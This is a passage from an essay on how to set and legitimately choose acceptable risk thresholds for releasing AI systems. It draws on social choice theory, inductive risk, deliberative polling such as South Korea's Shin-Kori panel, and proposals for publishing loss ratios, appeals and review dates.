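Suppose Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and therefore for society. If two coconuts have a value of zero, half the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half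 the value of pleasing only Bob, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In Jones's model, if every group assigns death a utility of 0 and life today a utility of 6, adding the groups' expected utilities with equal weights gives a limit of 5.2 percent. Karni and Weymark defend a different scale, on which each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If the best outcome is the 55-fold rise in consumption that the boldest group would aim for, this scale gives a limit of 4.5 percent. Other weights could produce any limit from 2 to 33 percent.

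The coin flips also show that in Harsanyi's society, as in Jones's models, it doesn't matter whether people's losses come together or separately. A regulator who uses the Dutch line's exponent of 2 disagrees, and must therefore reject one of the premises or argue that people also care about how many others die with them.

Another objection is that the theorem doesn't respect people's risk attitudes as much as it seems to. Dietrich (2025) argues that a person's utility combines their welfare with their attitude to risks in welfare. On this account, Harsanyi tacitly makes society neutral about risks in welfare, overruling anyone who isn't. Dietrich proposes that society adopt people's average attitude instead, which would raise the question of how to take the average again.

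Harsanyi also offered an argument from impartiality, in which an observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. If the observer maximises expected utility, they will rank policies by average utility. But Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, recall the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that the argument builds in the observer's own attitude to risk. Since that attitude is subjective, even perfectly impartial observers can reach different rankings, so impartiality doesn't settle whose attitude to use.

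### When people disagree about the odds

The fourth premise is plainly false for AI. Suppose two countries must decide together whether to allow a system that will give one of them a lasting economic lead. The leader will gain 10 units of utility and the other country will lose 30. Each country is 90 percent sure that it will lead, so each expects to gain

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6,

and both favour release. But whichever country leads, the two together lose 20. A regulator who adds up their utilities will refuse, whatever single probability the regulator uses. Respecting the countries' agreement would mean approving a release that is certain to do more harm than good.

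This conflict is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, that when people's beliefs differ, a society that maximises expected utility can't always respect unanimous preferences unless it follows a single person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a broader class of preferences. Letting people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure helps only if some probability falls within everyone's range. Otherwise, society has to give some people no weight.

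Mongin and Pivato describe three solutions. First, society can respect people's preferences about gambles, including the beliefs behind them. Second, it can respect only their preferences about final outcomes and choose its own way of handling uncertainty. Third, it can look for a compromise. The second option seems best for a deployment gate, because test results and expert judgement are a better guide to the odds than public opinion. Its drawback is that someone who thinks the official estimate is a hundred times too low will see the regulator follow their attitude to risk and still approve a release they consider reckless.

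### More cautious people, a bolder society

Even when people agree on the odds, a society's risk aversion is hard to define. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, requires that society respect unanimous preferences and become more risk-averse when its members do. He proves that if everyone maximises expected utility, society can meet both requirements only by following one person's risk preferences. It can switch to another person's only if people's preferences about risk-free outcomes change.

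An example shows why. A society has two members and can choose between a certain outcome and a gamble:

- Certain outcome: one person gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing.
- Gamble: a coin flip decides whether both get $20,000 or both get $60,000.

If both members are risk-neutral, society adds up the dollars. The certain outcome totals $100,000 and the gamble averages $80,000, so society takes the certain outcome. If both members become more risk-averse, with a γ of 0.5, their utility is proportional to the square root of income. With income measured in thousands of dollars, the certain outcome has a total utility of 10 and the gamble averages about 12.2. Society now prefers the gamble, although both members have become more risk-averse.

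A curved utility function penalizes inequality as well as risk, and the certain outcome is very unequal. A more risk-averse public could therefore justify a looser threshold for a system that would spread wealth widely.

Hayashi sees two ways to resolve the conflict. A society can accept that people's attitudes to risk also affect how it ranks outcomes that involve no risk, or it can stop treating those attitudes as matters of taste for which people are responsible. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) finds a similar conflict in judging how well off a single person is. No measure can be rational, respect the person's preferences and ignore their attitude to risk when there is no risk.

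### Combining people first or outcomes first

Harsanyi's first premise fails if people give extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows. Mogensen gives an example of two people who weight the better outcome by the square of its probability. They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Each values the coin flip at 11 × 0.5² = 2.75, so both prefer the certain 5. But the coin flip is sure to produce a total welfare of 11, while the certain option produces 10.

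A regulator who works out what each option is worth to each person and then adds up the results will reject the coin flip, while one who first adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome will choose it. This is a case of a dilemma that Simon Blessenohl identified, in which society must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes resolving this dilemma by focusing on the complaints people could make about a decision.

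Pettigrew would add up people's welfare before applying an attitude to risk. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), he argues that a decision-maker has to justify to people its attitude to risk, not its final choice. The two people in the example considered only their own welfare, while the decision-maker considered the total, so their disagreement with it is unsurprising. Mogensen answers with a case in which two options always give the same total and differ only in who gets which prize. Both people prefer the same option, but the totals tie under every attitude to risk. Someone who picked the option that neither person prefers could hardly defend it by saying that they had used the people's own attitude.

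For extinction, it makes no difference whether the regulator adds up welfare before or after applying people's attitudes to risk, provided everyone also shares equally in the benefits, because everyone then gains or loses together. The order does matter for harms that fall on a few people at random. Suppose a release will certainly kill 100 people, nobody knows which, and will give everyone else a small benefit, and that these benefits are together worth 150 lives. If the regulator adds up welfare first, the release passes because the total is certain to improve. But if each person's attitude to risk is applied first, squaring the probability of survival roughly doubles the weight of their tiny risk of death. The combined risk then counts as much as about 200 certain deaths, which outweighs the benefits, so everyone exposed would refuse the release.

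### Requiring everyone to agree

A regulator could avoid weighting or averaging people's risk attitudes by allowing a system's release only if everyone finds it acceptable. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) treats this rule as a model of deployment gates, in which failing one critical check blocks a release. The paper also lets the developer mix options, for example by sending 90 percent of requests to a powerful model and 10 percent to a safer one.

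In one of their examples, three stakeholders score three options from 0 to 1, and each stakeholder has a minimum acceptable score. The mix in the last column uses the three options 25, 60 and 15 percent of the time, respectively.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
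| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

At least one stakeholder rejects each option on its own, but all three accept the mix.

The developer doesn't know these scores and can only ask whether a stakeholder accepts or rejects a particular mix. In the basic procedure, the developer proposes a mix and asks each stakeholder in turn. When someone rejects it, the developer asks that person about other mixes until they find exactly where that person's acceptance begins. The developer then proposes a new mix that satisfies everyone whose limits are known, and repeats the process. It ends with a mix that everyone accepts or with proof that none exists.

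If there are three options and no mix works, at most three stakeholders are needed to show the conflict, and the procedure can identify them without extra work. For instance, if two stakeholders each require a different option to be chosen at least 60 percent of the time, no mix can satisfy both, so the developer should stop searching for one and find a safer option.

The method suits a committee better than a population, because the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of people. It also assumes that stakeholders judge a mix by its expected utility, so it could misjudge the limits of someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Choo and colleagues do not address strategic answers and leave noisy ones to future work. Noise could be a serious problem, because if each of 100 panel members independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable plan,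 the panel will block that plan 87 percent of the time.

The best-known objection to unanimity is that one extreme person can block every option. In the procedure, a stakeholder who rejects every option ends the search immediately. Suppose one person in 1,000 would refuse any release at all. A random panel of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, and a panel of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, so the outcome depends heavily on panel size. Requiring the whole public to agree would amount to a ban, since about half of the Australians surveyed refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe.

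A veto also protects only people who fear the release. Someone who badly needs the system's benefits could just as reasonably ask for a veto over holding it back, and if both sides had one, no decision would be permissible. Supporters of unanimity can reply that imposing a danger is worse than withholding a benefit. They can also count only reasonable refusals, as Buchak does, but then someone would have to decide which refusals are reasonable.

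A regulator could instead require that 90 percent of people accept the risk. If each person names the highest risk they would accept, the limit is simply the highest risk that at least 90 percent of people accept. Choosing among mixtures of many options is much harder. Choo and colleagues prove that finding the mixture that the most people accept is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when everyone's scores are known.

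### People who may never exist

All these methods need a list of the people affected. Mogensen argues that for decisions about the long-run future there is no suitable list, and that respect for people's attitudes to risk therefore gives little or no guidance. His argument runs as follows:

1. Respecting people's attitudes means working out what a gamble is worth to each person, by their own attitude, and then combining the results.
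2. To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know how well off they would be in every possible outcome.
3. A person who doesn't exist in some outcome has no level of welfare there, not even zero.
4. Decisions about humanity's long-run future affect who will exist.
5. For the people whose existence depends on the decision, the calculation in the first step therefore has no answer.

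Extinction is the clearest case. Someone born in 2150 exists only if humanity survives until then, so we can't ask how much risk of extinction they would have accepted in return for a richer world. The problem also arises without extinction. Releasing a powerful AI system would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so most people born in 2150 would never have existed without the release.

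One reply is to count only people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it leaves out nearly everyone in the long-run future. Another reply, which some philosophers accept, is to treat non-existence as a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare, even zero.

A more ingenious reply is to group outcomes by who exists in them. A regulator would work out what the gamble is worth to each member of a possible population, supposing that this population exists, and then weigh up the populations. Mogensen tests this idea with a gamble that has three equally likely outcomes:

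| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | doesn't exist |

The three outcomes have different populations, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10. With the squared weighting, the gamble is worth 4 + 6 × (2/3)² = 6.67. Now suppose Csaba would also exist in the third outcome, with a life worth living at a welfare of 1. The second and third outcomes then have the same population, so the regulator has to work out each person's prospects across both. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba's prospects are worth 0.25. These add up to only 5.25, so the whole gamble is now worth 4.56. Adding a life worth living has lowered the gamble's value, which is hard to accept.

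Pettigrew's method of adding up welfare first avoids the problem, because every outcome has a total whoever exists in it. Mogensen replies that the method no longer expresses respect for each person's attitude. Under it, a very cautious person might also see extinction as the safe option, because a long future could contain immense suffering as well as immense happiness. Pettigrew argues that total utilitarians who adopt the cautious attitudes common today should hasten extinction, and he takes this conclusion as a reason to doubt the style of argument behind it. A regulator who used this method couldn't assume that a more cautious attitude always means a stricter limit on extinction risk.

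If Mogensen is right, the loss of future generations can still be a strong reason for a strict limit, but that reason must rest on the value of humanity's future, not on the risk attitudes of people who may never live. His argument would also undermine Buchak's case for caution on behalf of future people whose attitudes we don't know. A regulator could still use living people's attitudes to limit the risk to the living. Many of them also care about later generations, as the Australians' support for a 50-year delay may suggest, and a survey can measure that concern. No method of combining risk attitudes can determine how much more weight future people deserve than the living give them, because that is a separate moral judgement.

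## What would make a choice of threshold legitimate

Surveys and formulas leave a wide range of possible thresholds, so someone still has to choose one on behalf of people who would have chosen differently. What could give anyone the right to do that? The question applies to both the officials who approve a system and the scientists who test it, because testers also make value judgements about which mistakes to risk.

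### Accepting a claim that might be wrong

Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a scientific claim inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk brings ethics into science itself:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
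4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction before they detonated it. He wanted to know why they thought that was sure enough, and whether they had ever thought about the decision in those terms.

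Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The result might be good enough for a vet who vaccinates pet monkeys but not for a doctor who vaccinates children. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will give at least one of them the wrong advice. Always using the doctor's standard wouldn't help, because the monkeys would go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

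A deployment gate has to turn a probability into a decision to pass or fail. If evaluators report a 0.5 percent chance that a system is unsafe, it passes at a loss ratio of 100 and fails at 1,000, and someone has to choose between those ratios. Jeffrey's proposal moves the value judgement from the evaluators to that person. This division of labour is still useful, because skill at testing AI systems doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much danger the public should face. Jeffrey also allowed for a separate decision on each use. A gate can do the same to some extent, by letting approved hospitals use a system that would fail if anyone could download it.

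The proposal works only if evaluators can estimate the probability without making value judgements of their own. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the more practical objection that scientists make choices about errors long before they reach a probability. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the request of the paper industry in 1990, and each examination found a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review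 often disagreed, so they voted and called four votes a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that review.

A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will undercount cancers, while treating them all as cancer will overcount them. Which choice is better depends on whether you worry more about harm to the public or about unnecessary regulation. An official who sees only the final count can't correct for the pathologist's choice.

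The same thing can happen in a test of an AI system. Suppose graders read 10,000 answers and find 40 that are clearly harmful and 60 that are borderline. The harm rate is 0.4 percent if they count the borderline answers as harmless and 1 percent if they count them as harmful. If the limit is 0.7 percent, how they count the borderline answers determines whether the system passes, and they may not know it.

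Hiding the limit and the developer's name from the graders would make it harder for them to favour a particular result, but it wouldn't stop them from being lenient in general. In the rat study, a lenient pathologist would tend to undercount tumours in both the dosed and undosed rats, so part of the error would cancel out when researchers compared the two groups. A gate compares one rate with a fixed limit, so none of the error cancels out. Evaluators should therefore report both 0.4 and 1 percent, and leave the choice between them to whoever sets the threshold.

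In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because they must report their findings in a form that officials can use. If a company's risk report allows only ratings such as "low" and "very low", its staff must choose a rating for a borderline estimate, and the sensible choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

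### Who has the standing to choose

A threshold is correct if it is set where it ought to be, and legitimate if the people who set it had the right to do so. Legitimacy gives people who disagree with a threshold a reason to accept it anyway. Britain's motorway speed limit of 70 mph is legitimate even if 60 would be better. An engineer who put up her own 60 mph signs would have no authority over anyone, however good her calculations were.

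The distinction matters for AI because nobody can prove which threshold is correct. But a fair procedure can justify a choice only among thresholds that reasonable people could defend. An elected government would be abusing its authority, for example, if it accepted a 20 percent risk of killing everyone in return for slightly better software.

*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) distinguishes between people who decide about a risk, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to it, though the same person can be in all three groups. Those who are exposed but have no say depend on the decision-makers and may be dominated by them. The paper also distinguishes accountability, the duty to explain why something happened, from liability, the duty to compensate those affected. Liability would do little for the victims of a catastrophe, because at Britain's £2 million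 per death, 10 million deaths would cost £20 trillion, more than any company could pay. The people who set the threshold therefore need to answer to others before the harm happens.

The table compares six parties that could choose the threshold. It shows which of the exposed people each party represents, what authority it has over the people exposed, what it knows, what it stands to gain or lose, and whom it answers to.

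| Chooser | Exposed people represented | Authority over them | Knowledge | Stake in the decision | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own staff | None | Best on the system, weaker on attackers | Profit from release | Owners and courts |
| Customer | Itself | None over others | Good on its own use | Benefits from using the system | Its own users, if anyone |
| Expert body | Nobody in particular | Only what a government gives it | Best on the probability of harm | Funding and reputation | Other experts |
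| Regulator | One country, indirectly | From the law, within its borders | Good if companies must share evidence | Blame for accidents, future jobs | Courts and legislature |
| Legislature | One country, through elections | Direct, within its borders | Weak on technical matters | Votes and donations | Voters |
| Randomly chosen citizens | One country, through sampling | Only what a government gives them | Weak at first, better after study | Usually small | Nobody, once they go home |

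Developers know the most about their systems, but they have no authority over strangers and they profit from a release. A customer can accept a risk to itself, as a patient can, but a bank that buys an AI agent can't consent for people who might suffer if criminals misuse the same model. Expert bodies are good at estimating the probability of harm but have no special claim to decide how much of it is acceptable. Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide that, but they would struggle to check an estimate.

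Randomly chosen citizens don't need donations or votes, and few of them would own shares in the developer. But nobody can remove them from office if they choose badly, so a government that follows their advice should remain responsible for the decision.

None of the six does well on every test, so it makes sense to divide the work. A legislature could set the loss ratio, or a range for it, after hearing from a citizens' panel. A regulator would apply it, independent experts would estimate the probability of harm, and the developer would supply evidence but have no vote.

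### The case for regulators

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, especially when a company's activities put other people at risk. This is a good reason to prefer regulators to companies, but it doesn't show that regulators have a better claim than legislatures or citizens' panels. The paper doesn't make that comparison, though it suggests that regulators could consult the public. It discloses that one author's spouse has equity in a frontier AI company, but this is little reason to distrust a conclusion that would reduce such companies' power.

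The first worry about regulators is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. AI companies hold most of the evidence and can offer officials much better salaries. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a company has met a risk threshold takes a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators may have to produce their own risk estimates. An agency that couldn't do that would mostly be approving the companies' figures.

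Regulators can also be too cautious. If a system kills 100 people, their families can blame the official who approved it, but nobody will know which 100 people a blocked system would have saved. An official who wants to keep their job may therefore set a stricter threshold than the public would want. Regulators' incentives could distort the threshold in either direction, and a loss ratio fixed by the legislature would protect against both.

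Secrecy makes both problems harder to notice. A government has good reasons to hide some of its tests, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. But those reasons don't apply to the loss ratio, because revealing that an agency counts an unsafe release as 1,000 times worse than a delay wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The American administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, and this is hard to justify for the part that sets the acceptable level of risk.

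The most serious objection concerns people abroad. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators may need to count harm worldwide, because frontier companies offer their services globally. Yet each regulator answers to a single country. Suppose an unsafe system would kill 1,000 people spread evenly across the world's population, and a safe one would save 10 lives, all in the United States. If a regulator counts everyone, the loss ratio is 100 and the highest acceptable chance that the system is unsafe is about 1 percent. But only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so a regulator who counted only American deaths would expect about 40. The loss ratio would fall to 4 and the highest acceptable chance would rise to 20 percent.

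This regulator could be honest, open and fully accountable to American voters, and still accept a risk twenty times higher than one who counted everyone's deaths equally. Other countries can ban the system at home, but that won't protect them from a weapon built with it elsewhere. The best solution would be an international agreement on the threshold. Without one, a national regulator can at least count foreign deaths equally and let foreign governments challenge its decisions, though neither step would give people abroad a vote.

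### What happens when citizens deliberate

In 2017, South Korea asked randomly chosen citizens whether it should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on a promise to stop the project. Work halted in July, and the plant's owner expected the three-month pause to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

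The organisers used deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, researchers first survey a representative sample of the public. Participants then receive balanced reading material, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants usually know more by the end.

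According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the Shin-Kori organisers invited 500 people, of whom 478 attended the first meeting in September and 471 voted in October. Each participant received a 70-page book, with two chapters written by the organising committee and the others by supporters and opponents of the reactors. A three-day session followed. In the final vote, 59.5 percent wanted to resume construction (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

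The balance of opinion changed little during this process. Among participants who had taken a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent beforehand, 59.3 percent after the reading and presentations, and 59.2 percent after the final session. More than a third of the panel was undecided at the start and hardly anyone was at the end, so the main change was that undecided people made up their minds, splitting in about the same proportions as everyone else. Some people may also have switched sides in both directions, which these totals wouldn't show.

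The process did change what happened next. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that Moon accepted the result and asked the people who had supported his pledge to do the same. He could do this without believing that the panel was correct, as long as he thought its decision deserved respect. An ordinary opinion poll showing 57 percent in favour would probably have had less authority with his supporters.

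The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the process for allowing too little time and giving too little weight to people who lived near the plant. Random sampling makes the second problem almost unavoidable. South Korea has about 51 million people, so a community of 10,000 beside the reactors would get, on average, about a tenth of a seat on a panel of 471. A panel on AI would need reserved seats, or a separate hearing, for any small group that faced much more danger than everyone else.

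Public deliberations about AI itself have mostly covered milder risks. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) and Meta held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108 people who didn't deliberate. Some opinions changed substantially. People who didn't use chatbots were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive, but the two groups' opinions generally moved towards each other.

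*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a smaller poll on Colorado's AI law that the lab ran in October 2025. The participants, 202 from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, discussed algorithms that make decisions about work, healthcare and housing. The margin of error with 202 people is about 7 percentage points, so a 53 to 47 split would not show what a majority of the public would want after deliberating.

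People change their minds more on some questions than on others. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes an AI governance workshop run by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. Only 30 percent of participants there changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

Participants in these deliberations were not asked to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Shin-Kori came closest, because the panel had to say yes or no to a hazardous project. But its members were deciding whether to finish or abandon two particular reactors, and their answer doesn't give a regulator a threshold to apply to the next reactor.

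Whoever runs a panel can also influence its answer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants choose from options someone else wrote. The preference-reversal experiments suggest how much this could matter for a threshold. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that a group's opinion tended to move towards the positions members supported aloud, especially when they gave good reasons. The moderator's decisions about who speaks could therefore matter too. AI companies are partners in a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab forum on AI agents. This may be fine for designing products, but a panel that sets a release threshold should get its questions, money and reading material from people with no stake in the release.

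A citizens' panel shows what a typical group of citizens thinks after studying the subject. The rest of the public hasn't deliberated, and may reasonably ask why the panel's view should bind them. One answer is that a legislature agreed in advance to use the panel and remains free to reject its advice.

Convening hundreds of people takes months, but a developer or regulator can save time by asking them for a threshold that will apply to every release over the next year or two. This is better than simulating them with language models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes simulations based on survey records from the Shin-Kori panel. One set of simulated citizens started with 29 percent in favour of resuming construction and another with about 70 percent, compared with 57 percent of the real people. The simulations also failed to reproduce how opinions changed.

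### Publishing the rule before the tests

Whoever chooses the threshold can follow procedures that make the choice easier to check and challenge. The simplest is for an agency to publish the loss ratio and the two losses it compares. The losses are needed because a ratio of 4 could come from counting moderate harm to everyone or from counting severe harm but leaving out foreign deaths.

Evaluators should publish their starting odds that a system is unsafe, with their reasons, as well as the ratio. By Kaur's formula, at a published ratio of 100, evaluators who assumed odds of 1 to 10 without disclosing them would need only half as many clean tests as evaluators who assumed even odds.

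The agency should also fix the ratio before anyone sees the test results, so that it can't adjust the standard to suit a particular system. Sometimes there will be a good reason to change the ratio later, for example if testers find that the system is unexpectedly good at designing medicines. The agency could then publish both ratios and ask a separate body to approve the change.

The rule also needs to specify what evidence to collect. The gates studied in *agent-risk* stop an AI agent when a monitor flags one of its actions. When the logs recorded that harm had occurred, but not whether it came before or after the point where the gate would have stopped the agent, the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence was up to 2.5 times greater. A strict limit declared in advance could then fail a safe agent because the logs didn't record when the harm occurred.

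### Two systems and three attitudes

An agency can also report whether a system would pass under several attitudes to risk. Suppose it uses loss ratios of 20, 100 and 1,000. Evaluators estimate that system A has a 0.02 percent chance of being unsafe, and the upper end of their range is 0.08 percent. For system B, they estimate 2 percent, with an upper end of 6 percent.

| Attitude | Loss ratio | Limit | System A | System B |
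|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least cautious | 20 | 4.8% | Passes | Passes on the main estimate, fails at the upper end |
| Middle | 100 | 0.99% | Passes | Fails |
| Most cautious | 1,000 | 0.1% | Passes | Fails |

System A passes whichever attitude to risk the agency adopts, so the agency can approve it without deciding whose attitude is right. System B passes only under the attitude of the least cautious people. By approving System B, the agency would impose their attitude on everyone else, and it would need a very good reason to do that.

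System B's result also depends on how the agency treats uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets developers compare the limit with either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval. If the agency uses the upper end, B fails for everyone. An agency that left this choice open until after the tests could pass or fail B without changing its published ratio.

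The hard cases are in between, such as a system with a 0.3 percent chance of being unsafe, which passes at ratios of 20 and 100 but fails at 1,000. Even if the agency reports all three results, it still needs a person or body with the standing to pick a ratio. But reporting them shows the public that the decision depends on attitudes to risk and that more testing might not resolve it.

Choosing the range is a value judgement. If the agency added a ratio of 10,000, the limit for the most cautious people would be 0.01 percent, and system A would no longer meet everyone's limit. The agency should therefore set the range in advance too, ideally using surveys or a citizens' panel.

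### Estimates that developers shade to pass

All of these rules concern the threshold, but a developer can often pass a threshold by lowering its risk estimate. At a ratio of 100, the developer of system B would pass if it cut its estimate from 2 percent to just 0.9 percent. When competent experts can differ by a factor of a hundred, outsiders would find it very hard to prove such a change dishonest. The developer's staff may even believe the lower figure. Publishing the limit beforehand makes it easier to lower the estimate to pass, because everyone knows what estimate the developer needs.

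Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require companies to use several outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into steps. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much the system helps an attacker come up with the idea, acquire the materials, produce them in quantity, prepare them for use, and release them. No assessor would know what figure was needed to pass.

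Splitting the estimate helps less if all the assessors err in the same direction. Suppose system B's 2 percent is the product of five probabilities, and each assessor's figure is a fifth too low. The combined estimate is then 0.66 percent, about a third of the correct value, and B passes at a ratio of 100 because of five small errors that nobody would notice separately. Some assessors should therefore be people the developer neither chose nor pays.

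### Appeals and review dates

Appeals can correct an agency's mistakes, but which mistakes they correct depends on who can appeal. Suppose an agency blocks ten safe systems and approves ten unsafe ones. If only developers can appeal, and half of their ten appeals succeed, five safe systems stay blocked and all ten unsafe ones stay approved. People exposed to the risk, including those abroad, should have the same right to appeal as developers.

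There should also be a short wait between approval and release to leave time for an appeal, which would be useless once the system was already helping someone build a weapon. The appeal body should check the evidence and whether the agency followed its own rule. If it could also substitute its own attitude to risk for the agency's, the agency's published ratio would mean little, and each side would look for a more sympathetic judge.

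A review date keeps an old threshold from remaining in force by default, which matters because the benefits of AI, the available safeguards and public attitudes could all change within a year or two. The law needs to state what happens if the review is late. If the threshold expired, developers who wanted a looser one would have a reason to cause delays, so it should stay in force until the agency replaces it.

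Once people have downloaded a model, no agency can recall every copy, so a review that tightens the threshold would affect only later systems. An agency could partly allow for this by using a higher loss ratio for models that anyone can download than for those the developer can switch off.
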